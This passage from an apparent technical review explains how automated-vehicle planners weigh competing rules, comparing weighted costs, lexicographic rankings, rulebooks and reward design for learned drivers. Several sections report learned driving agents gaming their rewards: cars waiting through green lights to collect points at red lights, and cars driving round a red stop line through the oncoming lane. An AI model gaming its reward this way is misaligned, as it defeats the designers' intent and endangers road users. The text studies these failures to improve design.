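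These percentages measure costs in the planner's own model, not injuries or crashes. They are also not enough to judge whether the trade is fair, since an 8 per cent increase in a large risk could outweigh a 20 per cent reduction in a small one. The other vehicles in the simulations never react to the automated car, and Tolksdorf and colleagues set other people's uncertainty by hand because models for estimating it are still at an early stage. A limit on each person's risk would need the same estimates to be accurate in absolute terms, whereas a planner that only compares trajectories can tolerate an error that affects every trajectory equally.

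## Ranking requirements that cannot all be met

A planner that checks trajectories against several requirements will sometimes find that every candidate breaks at least one of them. For example, if a broken-down van blocks the lane, the car has to stay stuck behind it or cross a solid line. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes: other road users break traffic rules, the requirements are too restrictive, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. The car could stop, but that may break a requirement too. The planner can instead rank the requirements and give up the least important ones first.

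### Breaking the least important rules by the least

Minimum-violation planning looks for the trajectory that breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) requires the trajectory to reach the goal. Among trajectories that do, the planner minimises rule-breaking, starting with the most important group of rules, and resolves ties by choosing the quickest.

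Reyes Castro and colleagues measure a breach by how long it lasts, so a car that is 5 centimetres over the line for three seconds does worse than one that is fully in the oncoming lane for two. Halder and colleagues describe two ways round a broken-down vehicle that stray equally far from the lane, although only one of them returns to it. Measuring only the greatest distance would rate the two the same. Halder and colleagues add distance to a weighted duration, so a planner that ranks its rules may still need a weight inside a rule.

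In their design, an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that meets every requirement, and another program may try to repair one that falls short. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if these steps fail. Because its plans break rules by design, a safety operator or an automatic checker should approve them. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

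### One cyclist, three answers

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and the rules require 1.0 metre of clearance. The oncoming lane is empty. The planner has three options. The weighted sum in the last column uses invented weights, adding 100 points per metre of missing clearance, 10 per metre over the centre line and 0.1 per second of delay.

| Option | Missing clearance | Distance over the centre line | Delay | Weighted sum |
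|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass in lane, 0.95 m from the cyclist | 0.05 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass with full clearance | 0 | 0.4 m | 0 | 4 |
| Wait behind | 0 | 0 | 60 s | 6 |

A planner that minimises the weighted sum crosses the centre line, although other weights could make it pass in lane or wait.

Under a strict ranking, or lexicographic ordering, the planner compares options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Suppose clearance comes first, the centre line second and delay third. Passing within the lane is ruled out because it leaves 5 centimetres too little clearance. Crossing the line and waiting tie on clearance, so the planner rejects crossing the line and the car waits, even if the delay is an hour.

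A ranking with tolerances counts a rule as met if the breach is within a set margin. With a margin of 0.1 metres on both distances, passing in lane at 0.95 metres now meets the clearance rule, but crossing the line by 0.4 metres still breaks the second rule. Passing in lane and waiting are then tied, so the planner compares their delays and the car passes in lane.

The three methods therefore each choose a different option from the same measurements. The order of the rules matters just as much. A strict ranking that put delay first would reject waiting. The car would then cross the centre line if clearance ranked second, or pass within its lane if the centre-line rule ranked second.

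Designers can measure the margin from full compliance, which makes it fixed, or from the best remaining candidate, as Jia and How (2026) do in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*. Suppose a narrow road leaves only two options, which miss the required clearance by 0.30 and 0.38 metres, and the margin is 0.1 metres. If the margin is fixed, the options exceed it by 0.20 and 0.28 metres, so the first is chosen. If it is measured from the best candidate, the options count as equal because they differ by only 0.08 metres, and the choice depends on the next rule.

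### Rules without a fixed order

A designer may not want to rank every rule against every other. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores an outcome, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse breaches. If a car couldn't get below the speed limit, a yes-or-no rule would give it the same score whether or not it slowed down slightly, so one of their versions multiplies the time above the limit by the highest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score.

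A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities. One rule can rank above another, two can have equal rank, or the designer can leave them unranked against each other. The rulebook compares outcomes as follows:

X is at least as good as Y if, for every rule that X breaks more than Y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that X breaks less.

Suppose clearance and lane-keeping are unranked against each other, but both rank above delay. Waiting behind the cyclist beats each way of passing, because it takes longer but does better on a more important rule. Neither way of passing beats the other, so if waiting were impossible, the car could do either. The developers could accept this or rank one of the two rules above the other. A rulebook doesn't treat any outcome as infeasible, so the planner always has a least bad option, even if every option is terrible.

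Censi and colleagues tried different rulebooks on a planner for nuTonomy's research car. In one test, a stationary vehicle blocked the lane, and the top rule was to avoid getting stuck. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane-keeping. Reversing the order kept the path in the lane, but it passed the vehicle closer than the clearance rule allowed.

Another test made a crash unavoidable. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres away, moving slowly towards it. At the permitted braking rate, it needed 12.9 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle in that lane more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming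 the wrong way. Under this strict ranking, the planner chose a faster crash over one that would be the car's fault, and it would have done so however large the difference in speed. Censi and colleagues think that regulations made after public debate, not engineers, should settle such priorities.

NuTonomy's rulebooks for a limited driving area had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". These would fall into about a dozen priority groups, with an average of around 17 rules each. A rulebook can combine rules of equal rank with a weighted sum, so a large rulebook could still contain many weights.

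### Rulebooks for uncertain outcomes

The original method compares outcomes once they are known, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The breach is then

max(risk − threshold, 0)

All trajectories at or below a rule's threshold count as equal on that rule. This stops the planner from making everything else worse for tiny improvements on important rules.

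The designer can choose a risk measure for each rule. Expected cost is the average breach over all possible outcomes, and the worst case is the largest breach. Value at risk is the level that the breach stays at or below with a chosen probability, such as 99.5 per cent. Conditional value at risk is roughly the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1 per cent.

In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone will step out whatever the car does. Slowing at all adds 0.9 percentage points, because someone may take it as a sign that the car is giving way, and braking harder than 3 metres per second squared adds another 1 percentage point. The cost of a collision is the square of the car's speed at impact.

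| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Expected cost | Average of worst 1% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 22.5 | 225 |
| Brake gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | 175 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold speed, move 1 m out of lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions is the top rule, followed by lane-keeping. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, with no order between them. Gentle braking has a better worst case than holding speed, but nearly eight times the expected cost, because it makes people more likely to step into the road.

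Any of the four trajectories can rank first, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that none is best for every choice of risk measure and threshold. If the designer uses value at risk at 99.5 per cent with a threshold of 0, holding speed is best, because its 0.1 per cent chance of a collision is acceptable and it breaks no other rule. At 99.95 per cent that chance is too high, so the car brakes to a stop, or moves out of its lane if the lane-keeping threshold allows a full metre. With the worst-case measure and a threshold of 200, gentle braking is best if the lane-keeping threshold is below 1 metre. The ranking uses no weights, but the choice of risk measure can matter as much as a weight would.

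Wongpiromsarn also proves that the extended rulebook is still a rulebook, so it can't rank one trajectory above a second, the second above a third and the third above the first. Wongpiromsarn further proves that any trajectory that meets every threshold is optimal, meaning no other trajectory beats it, and that if at least one such trajectory exists, no others are optimal. In that case, satisficing and optimising pick from the same set. A designer who wants the car to choose safer trajectories from that set could add a lower-ranked rule that counts all remaining collision risk.

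Another result concerns how the planner can explain its choices. If a rejected trajectory breaches some rule less than the chosen one does, the chosen one must do better on a rule that isn't lower in rank, in at least one situation that could occur. When the rulebook selects gentle braking, for example, the planner can justify the lost speed by pointing to the slower impact if someone steps out regardless. This explanation is valid, but it doesn't show that the choice was wise, because that situation has a probability of only 0.1 per cent and gentle braking does worse on average.

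Existing planning algorithms for rulebooks apply directly only when the risk measure is an average and breaches add up along the trajectory. Wongpiromsarn expects the method to be most useful for comparing a small set of trajectories from several planners.

### Filtering by a threshold in a learned planner

A learned planner can also put one requirement ahead of another. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents CoPhy, which generates 256 candidate trajectories and gives each two scores. The "cognitive" score estimates how well the trajectory fits the meaning of the scene or a command from the passenger. The "physical" score is higher for trajectories close to what an expert driver would do. CoPhy discards every candidate whose cognitive score is below a threshold, then takes the one with the highest physical score.

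Wu and colleagues tested different thresholds on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Driving scores peaked at a threshold of 0.6, but the team chose 0.7 because it made the car follow commands more reliably. At 0.6, a candidate with a cognitive score of 0.61 could pass the filter and be selected for its physical score while plainly ignoring the passenger. The benchmark results could not determine how much driving performance to give up for obedience.

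In a separate comparison before the final stage of training, adding the cognitive score and filter raised the overall driving score only from 88.6 to 88.9 out of 100. The car left more time before possible collisions, but did slightly worse at making progress and staying within the drivable area.

The order of the two scores affects safety. In one demonstration, a passenger told the car to run a red light, and it did. Wu and colleagues say that the planner's predictions of the road ahead still guard against collisions during such commands. However, the rule uses the physical score only to choose among candidates that have passed the filter, so if every obedient candidate were dangerous, it would still pick one of them. A designer who wanted to put safety first would filter on collision risk before considering commands. The rule also selects nothing if every candidate scores below 0.7, whereas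 Jia and How's margin always leaves at least one candidate.

### Trivial breaches and sudden jumps

The main objection to strict ranking is that the smallest breach of a high rule outweighs any gain on the rules below it, as in the hour-long wait behind the cyclist. In a numerical example from Halder and colleagues, an option with breaches of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second beats one with breaches of 3.006 and 2, because its breach of the first rule is 0.001 smaller.

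Their remedy is to sort breaches into intervals and compare only the interval numbers. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour could then count as equally bad, and exceeding it by 10 as worse. But the lowest interval contains only full compliance, so passing the cyclist at 0.95 metres would still rank worse than passing at 1.0. To accept the closer pass, the designer would have to rewrite the rule to require less clearance.

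The intervals also let the planner turn the ranking into an ordinary cost. In Halder and colleagues' example with the broken-down vehicle, collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has levels 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3. The cost is

32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

The two lower rules can add at most 27, so they cannot outweigh a collision. Leaving the lane adds at most 3, which is less than one level of progress. A standard optimiser can therefore follow the ranking exactly by minimising one number. This is useful because, according to *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025), the amount of computation required has limited the use of ranked preferences in real-time systems.

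*Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that, with continuous measurements, no single score can reproduce a strict ranking in general. Under any finite weights, the planner will accept a small enough breach of a higher-ranked requirement for a large enough gain on a lower-ranked one. If the score drops by 1,000 points per metre of missing clearance and by 6 points for the 60-second wait, the planner will sacrifice up to 6 millimetres of clearance to avoid waiting. A defender of weighting can reply that this trade is sensible, and that the real fault lies in the strict ranking, which doesn't let the planner sacrifice even a millimetre.

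Penlington and colleagues start with a weighted sum of all the rules and gradually shrink the weights on the less important ones. This lets the less important rules guide the search early on. Solving for one rule at a time can lead to a poor solution, because the search ignores the less important rules while working on the top one.

Tolerances reduce the problem of trivial breaches, but they make the car's behaviour change abruptly at the margin. With a margin of 0.1 metres, the car passes the cyclist if it can leave 0.91 metres and waits for a minute if it can leave only 0.89, so a sensor error of 2 centimetres could change what it does. A weighted sum can also switch suddenly between options, but the options score equally at the switching point, so a small error does little harm by the planner's own measure.

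Smaller intervals make each jump smaller. In 10,000 randomly generated mathematical problems with eight rules each, Halder and colleagues found that using more intervals brought the results closer to a strict ranking. But a strict ranking causes the oversensitivity that the intervals were meant to fix, so very fine intervals bring it back.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Tolerances can also make preferences circular. Suppose the car has three ways to pass the cyclist, with clearance ranked above delay and a margin of 0.1 metres:

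| Option | Missing clearance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 0 | 20 s |
| Middle pass | 0.08 m | 10 s |
| Close pass | 0.16 m | 0 |

If the planner compares the three passes in pairs, the middle pass beats the wide one because their clearances count as equal and the middle pass is quicker. The close pass beats the middle one for the same reason. But the wide pass beats the close one because their clearances differ by 0.16 metres, which is more than the margin. The planner's choice therefore depends on the order in which it compares them.

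Jia and How avoid the circle by comparing every candidate with the best one. The wide pass has the best clearance, but the middle pass is within 0.1 metres of it and is chosen because it causes less delay. If a parked lorry rules out the wide pass, the middle pass has the best clearance. The close pass is then within the margin and is chosen instead. Removing an option the car wasn't going to take therefore brings it 8 centimetres closer to the cyclist.

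A fixed threshold like Wongpiromsarn's doesn't have this problem. The wide and middle passes meet it and the close pass doesn't, so the middle pass ranks first whether or not the wide one is available. This is a good reason to fix the margin in advance for a rule that protects other people. A weighted sum also avoids circular rankings, because each option's total doesn't depend on the other options.

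### Ranking against weighting in practice

Defenders of ranking argue that weights which suit one scene can fail in another. With the weights from the cyclist example, a 60-second wait adds a penalty of 6 points and a five-minute wait adds 30. If the car can't cross the centre line, it would score better by passing with up to 0.3 metres too little clearance than by waiting five minutes, even though the longer wait doesn't make passing any safer for the cyclist.

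Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises, as Halder and colleagues point out. Suppose three trajectories have scores for risk and delay of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), where lower is better. If the two weights add up to 1, the middle trajectory's weighted sum is always 6, while at least one of the others has a sum of 5 or less. No choice of weights will therefore select the middle trajectory. A strict ranking won't select it either, but a ranking that puts risk first and allows risk scores of up to 6 will.

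Jia and How compared the two methods on a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to avoid steps too high for it to climb and, as a lower priority, keep off lawns. Both methods adjusted the paths proposed by a learned navigation system. The robot made 60 trips, and the researchers repeated each set three times.

| Method | Successful trips out of 60 | Average distance on lawn | Average distance driven |
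|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 27.2 m |
| Weighted sums (three best settings) | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Ranking with tolerances | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 36.9 m |

The ranking did better on both requirements but made the robot drive about 9 metres further per trip. Jia and How attribute its advantage to the variation between trips, because a long route can build up a far larger lawn penalty than a short one and a fixed weight then doesn't preserve the priorities. Most of the improvement came from reshaping the paths. When the robot only used the ranking to choose among the original paths, it still drove 7.01 metres on lawns, so ranking may help little when a planner's candidate paths are poor.

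A well-tuned weighted sum matched the ranking on tasks with a robot arm, where the sizes of the costs varied less, but the ranking worked over a much wider range of settings. The costs in driving probably vary more like those in the delivery task, since delays can range from a second to several minutes, but the experiment did not include traffic.

A ranking can also fail when the planner looks only a short way ahead. In three of its 12 failed trips, the delivery robot followed ground that looked acceptable into a dead end, where the only way out was back up a kerb it couldn't climb.

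## Training a driver to maximise a reward or to reach a target

A planner with a cost function or a ranking compares trajectories while the car is moving. A learned driver does most of its comparing during training, so its designers have to build their standard into the training goal.

Bouton and colleagues trained their left-turning car with reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each step. A driving agent might gain 1 point per kilometre and lose 100 points for a crash. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Each practice run, or episode, ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher total rewards more likely. Over millions of episodes, this pushes the policy towards the highest average total, so a reward works like a weighted cost with the sign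 reversed.

### Rewards that favoured crashing

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 publications, ten of them in detail. For nine of those ten, they could compare the scores for a car that stays parked and a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

They also worked out how often a car would have to crash before a reward rated driving no better than staying parked. Suppose the reward pays r per kilometre, deducts P for a crash and gives nothing for standing still. A car that crashes once every d kilometres earns r × d between crashes and then loses P. Driving and parking score the same when

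r × d − P = 0, so d = P / r

With r = 1 and P = 100, this indifference point is 100 kilometres per collision. A car that crashed once every 110 kilometres would gain 110 points and lose 100 over that distance, so it would score higher than a car that never set out.

Knox and colleagues reach the same figure from the success rate of single trips. If a trip of length L succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway, driving and parking are equal when

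p × rL + (1 − p) × (rL/2 − P) = 0

This gives p/(1 − p) = P/(rL) − ½ successful trips per crash. Each crash also adds half a trip, so the distance per crash is (P/(rL) − ½ + ½) × L, which is again P/r, whatever the length of the trip.

For comparison, the researchers estimated how far three groups of American drivers travel per police-reported collision. By age, drivers aged 50 to 60 went furthest and those aged 16 and 17 the least far. The third group was drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, whose risk the researchers assumed to be 37 times that of sober drivers the same age. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

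American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, according to figures cited in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). To set the indifference point at that rate, a designer who awards 1 point per kilometre would have to deduct 829,000 points for a crash.

Designers kept the penalty low because a learner crashes constantly at first, and a heavy penalty can teach it to stay parked, as happened to the left-turn learner that trained without a probability limit. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as results. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.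 All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they liked the driving.

Penalties for delay can cause a similar problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that meets a stationary obstacle and scores better by hitting it than by waiting. If the car loses 1 point per second of waiting, and loses 100 points for a crash that ends the episode, it scores higher by crashing whenever the wait would exceed 100 seconds. The review also criticises fixed crash penalties, which are the same for a low-speed bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative it describes multiplies the penalty by the square of the car's speed plus 0.5.

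The indifference point shows when driving earns more reward than parking, but it doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. If two policies complete the same trips, the one that crashes less earns more reward, even when the penalty is tiny. A low penalty causes harm when the car has to make less progress to avoid a crash, or when it can't drive safely, as in a blizzard, and should stay parked.

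### What large-scale training does now

The rewards in the audit date from 2021 or earlier. Training has changed a great deal since then, mainly through far more practice rather than stricter crash penalties.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow by self-play, in which the same policy controls every road user. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The reward still combines several terms, for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. But each simulated driver has its own random weights for these terms, which the policy receives as an input. Some drivers are therefore cautious and others run red lights, and the policy has to drive among all of them. The designer can change the weights later without retraining the policy.

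With weights that put safety first, the policy averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The human figure is 829,000, but the two aren't equivalent because every car in the simulation ran the same careful policy. In a separate test based on recorded traffic, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that five collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault.

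Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce the method on a map of Tartu, in Estonia, and published their weights. Each waypoint is worth 0.25 points, and a collision costs

C × (1 + 0.1 × speed)

where C is a random number between 0 and 1. The waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. With a limit of 10 metres per second, that makes 20 waypoints, or 5 points, per kilometre. A crash at that speed costs at most 2 points. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the indifference point is 2/5 of a kilometre, so this reward would favour driving over parking even for a car that crashed every 400 metres or so.

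The trained policy drove far better than that. On three benchmarks, the better of the team's two policies hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's did. The policy could usually collect the same waypoints without crashing, and for drivers with C of at least 0.5, a crash also ended the run and all later rewards. The team's training data suggest that changing the size of a penalty matters most when the penalty is very small. Simulated drivers with a low penalty weight for leaving the road left it more often, but increases above 0.25 made no difference. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one vehicle had a C below 0.1, although only about 19 per cent of all pairs would include such a vehicle.

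The policy did worse at red lights. The simulator penalised it for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In 16 per cent of the 110 violations the team examined, the car used the oncoming lane to drive round the line. Nearly all the rest came from a difference between the training rule and the benchmark's rule. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. A yes-or-no threshold based on the same line would have had the same loophole.

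Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the long sum of terms with one main source of reward, progress along the route:

reward = percentage of route completed in this step × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are normally 1 but fall when the car speeds or breaks another soft rule. A crash or a red-light violation ends the episode and sets T to 1; otherwise T is 0. A whole route is worth 100 points, however long the car takes.

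The fixed total fixes a flaw in an older reward, which continuously gave the car points for standing still at a red light. Some cars had learned to wait through the green light to collect more points at the next red one. The simple reward also worked better with large amounts of data. When Jaeger and colleagues quadrupled the number of samples behind each update, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100 under the older reward and rose from 21 to 38 under theirs. With 300 million samples, the score under the simple reward reached 64. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it was given the type of hazard in advance.

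CaRL's reward would also fail the parked-car test, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and one that stays parked earns none. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route, and that loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. A crash at the halfway point loses 51 points in all, but one with 2 per cent of the route left loses only 3. The reward includes no bonus for arriving early, so the car usually has little to gain from risking a crash.

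*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. If those were the only possible results, the reward would favour setting out whenever success was more likely than failure. Self-play with such a reward can also produce habits that work among copies of the policy but confuse people, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. The team therefore trained a second model to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the policy for departing from that model's behaviour.

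In tests against recorded human traffic, the imitation penalty cut at-fault collisions from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent of scenarios. A model that had learned mainly by imitation from 52 days of driving had at-fault collisions in 1.6 per cent. But the penalty raised the share of scenarios in which the car left the road from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. If the two failures count equally, this cancels more than half of the gain. The recorded cars couldn't react to the policy, and each scenario lasted only nine seconds. *SPACeR* uses a much larger model of human driving for the same purpose as the penalty.

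Self-play has continued to improve. *TerraZero* (2026), which uses self-play alone, reports a higher score on the nuPlan benchmark than Gigaflow's 93.8 and CaRL's 90.6. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to camera images by having a camera-based driver copy a teacher trained in the Gigaflow style. This took about 3,000 times fewer steps to reach a given score than reinforcement learning directly from images. PlusAI says in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it trains autonomous lorries by self-play. Some researchers still build the reward from many hand-weighted terms. In *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), for example, a collision subtracts 500 points and reaching the goal adds 200.

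All the test results since Gigaflow come from simulated driving, and all these methods still maximise a reward. The alternatives that follow have much less evidence behind them, because their results are theorems or toy experiments that don't involve driving.

### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for a target range on several measures at once. The designer might ask for an average trip time of 24 to 26 minutes and an average energy use of 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours. The agent never combines the measures into a single score, and once both averages are in range, a shorter trip or lower energy use does not count as better.

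Before the agent starts, the algorithm needs one more reference policy than there are measures. It calculates the average totals that each policy would achieve from every situation, working backwards from the end. With two measures, the three results form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any point inside it by mixing the policies. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. For each corner, find the actions whose achievable results lie between the current target and that corner.
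2. Pick one candidate from each of these groups, and one more from all the available actions. The designer can use any method here, including a preference for cautious actions.
3. For each candidate, move the target, and shrink it if necessary, until it fits within what the agent can achieve after that action.
4. Choose probabilities for the candidates so that their targets average out within the current target, giving as much probability as possible to the candidate picked from all the actions.
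5. Draw a candidate at random, carry it out, and see what happens. Move and shrink its target again to suit the new situation.

Suppose trip time is the only measure and the target is 24 to 26 minutes. At the first junction, the reference policies would average 20 to 24 minutes by motorway and 26 to 30 by the back road. The agent can set a target of 22 to 24 minutes for the motorway and 26 to 28 for the back road, and choose each road with probability one half. The two targets then average 24 to 26 minutes, which matches the overall target.

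If the original target overlaps with what the reference policies can achieve, the algorithm guarantees that the average totals will fall within the target. Suitable reference policies exist for any achievable target. But the guarantee covers only the average. In the example, the agent never aims for 24 to 26 minutes on an actual trip, because it aims below that range on the motorway and above it on the back road. That may be acceptable for trip times, but a car that left an average of 1.5 metres beside cyclists could leave 2.8 metres half the time and 0.2 metres the other half. The designer would have to count close passes instead and set a target near zero.

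The proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete situation, that it knows the probability of every possible result, and that no situation recurs. Adding a clock to the description of each situation prevents recurrence, but a car doesn't know the probabilities of what other drivers will do. The preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions, but that number is enormous in traffic, as it was in the left-turn study.

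### Sampling from the best of a trusted driver

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed another alternative, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with a trusted source of behaviour, such as human driving, and ranks the possible actions by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than always taking the top action, and chooses each action in proportion to how often the trusted source would. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of what human drivers do, so it never does anything that they wouldn't.

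This puts a limit on harm, even harm that the score leaves out. Let p₀(a) be the probability that the trusted source takes action a, and p(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The kept actions make up a fraction q of the source's behaviour, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of 0. For every action, therefore,

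p(a) ≤ p₀(a) / q

Let h(a) be the harm from an action, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm = Σ p(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p₀(a) × h(a)

The last sum is the trusted source's expected harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. With q = 0.1 and human driving as the source, the limit is ten times the expected harm of human driving.

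The quantilizer can reach that limit. Suppose one of 1,000 human trips ends in a crash, and the score rewards only speed. If the crash is among the fastest 100 trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws it one time in 100, which is ten times the human rate. If the crash is among the slower 900, the quantilizer never draws it. A maximiser that always copies the fastest trip would crash every time if that trip ended in the crash.

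The table shows what different values of q would allow, if human trips scored evenly between 0 and 100 and human drivers crashed once every 829,000 kilometres:

| q | Average score | Limit on harm, relative to humans | Fewest kilometres per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 times | 829,000 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 2 times | 414,500 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 10 times | 82,900 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 times | 8,290 |

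The bound cannot guarantee safer driving than the source, because q is at most 1. A good score might still make the car safer than human drivers, but the designer would need other evidence to show that. The source would have to be a model trained on human driving, so the bound would be relative to the harm that model would cause, including harm from any mistakes it had learned.

These figures assume that the quantilizer draws once for a whole trip. If it draws separately at each decision, the limits multiply. With q = 0.1, two decisions allow up to 100 times the source's harm, and a planner that makes ten decisions a second would have a limit of 10³⁰ times after three seconds. To keep the limit at ten times for an hour, or 36,000 decisions, q would have to be about 0.99994. The car could then discard only the worst 0.006 per cent of human behaviour at each decision, and would drive almost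 exactly like the model.

Cornelisse and colleagues' imitation penalty resembles this idea but constrains the policy less. Their policy can take actions that the human model never would, as long as the reward makes up for the penalty. If it gives such an action a probability of one half at some decision and scales down the other probabilities in proportion, their measure of the departure from human driving rises by only ln 2, or about 0.69, before weighting. This freedom lets the policy become better than its human model, but the quantilizer's guarantee no longer holds.

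### Ending the search at a target

A learning agent also has to decide how long to keep exploring its options. Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. A satisficing agent stops exploring once an option reaches its target. This would be valuable on public roads, where exploring could mean trying manoeuvres with unknown results.

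Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a rule that always takes the option with the highest value of

number of tries × (average reward so far − target)

Suppose option A has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and option B 0.6 over two. With a target of 0.7, A has a value of −2.1 and B has a value of −0.2, so the agent explores the less familiar B. With a target of 0.3, A has a value of 0.7 and B has a value of 0.6, so the agent stays with A. When both options average above the target, the rule can favour the more familiar one even if its average is lower.

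Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if any option's true success rate is above the target, the agent eventually chooses only satisfactory options. Without prior knowledge, regret (the expected loss compared with choosing the best option every time) keeps growing for any method. Under their rule, it stays below a fixed limit if the target is halfway between the best and second-best success rates, though the proof uses some approximations that they checked by simulation. Setting such a target requires knowledge that a designer often won't have, and only the best option meets it, so satisficing becomes the same as optimising.

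A lower target can make the agent succeed less often. If two options succeed 90 and 60 per cent of the time and the target is 50 per cent, the agent may settle on the second permanently. Over 1,000 tries, it would then succeed about 300 fewer times than if it had always chosen the first.

A target that is too high causes a different problem, which Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi examined in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (November 2026). Suppose the target is 1 and the two options succeed 80 and 50 per cent of the time. Both fall short, so each try lowers the chosen option's value, on average by 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The agent keeps switching to whichever option has the higher value, which keeps the two values roughly equal. It therefore tries the better option 2.5 times as often as the worse one, which still gets about 29 per cent of the tries however much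 the agent learns.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options, random success rates and a target of 1. Regret grew linearly when the target was fixed. A second version lowered the target towards the best average yet observed as evidence grew that the other options were worse. This reduced regret, but the proof of limited regret no longer applies.

A fleet operator could reasonably lower a punctuality target in this way if no route gets its cars to their destination on time every day. For collision risk, the method has the same drawback as Simon's moving aspiration level.

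### Satisfied without doing the task

A reward with a fixed maximum seems safer to pursue than an unlimited one, because it limits how much an agent can gain by cheating. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this idea with agents in small grid worlds. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received a reward for reaching the goal and also had three "needs", for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew over time, and the agent earned points by relieving it.

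The total need D is the sum of the squares of the three, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each step pays the fall in D. Over an episode the steps in between cancel out:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … = D at the start − D at the end

Since D is never negative, the agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs, whatever it does.

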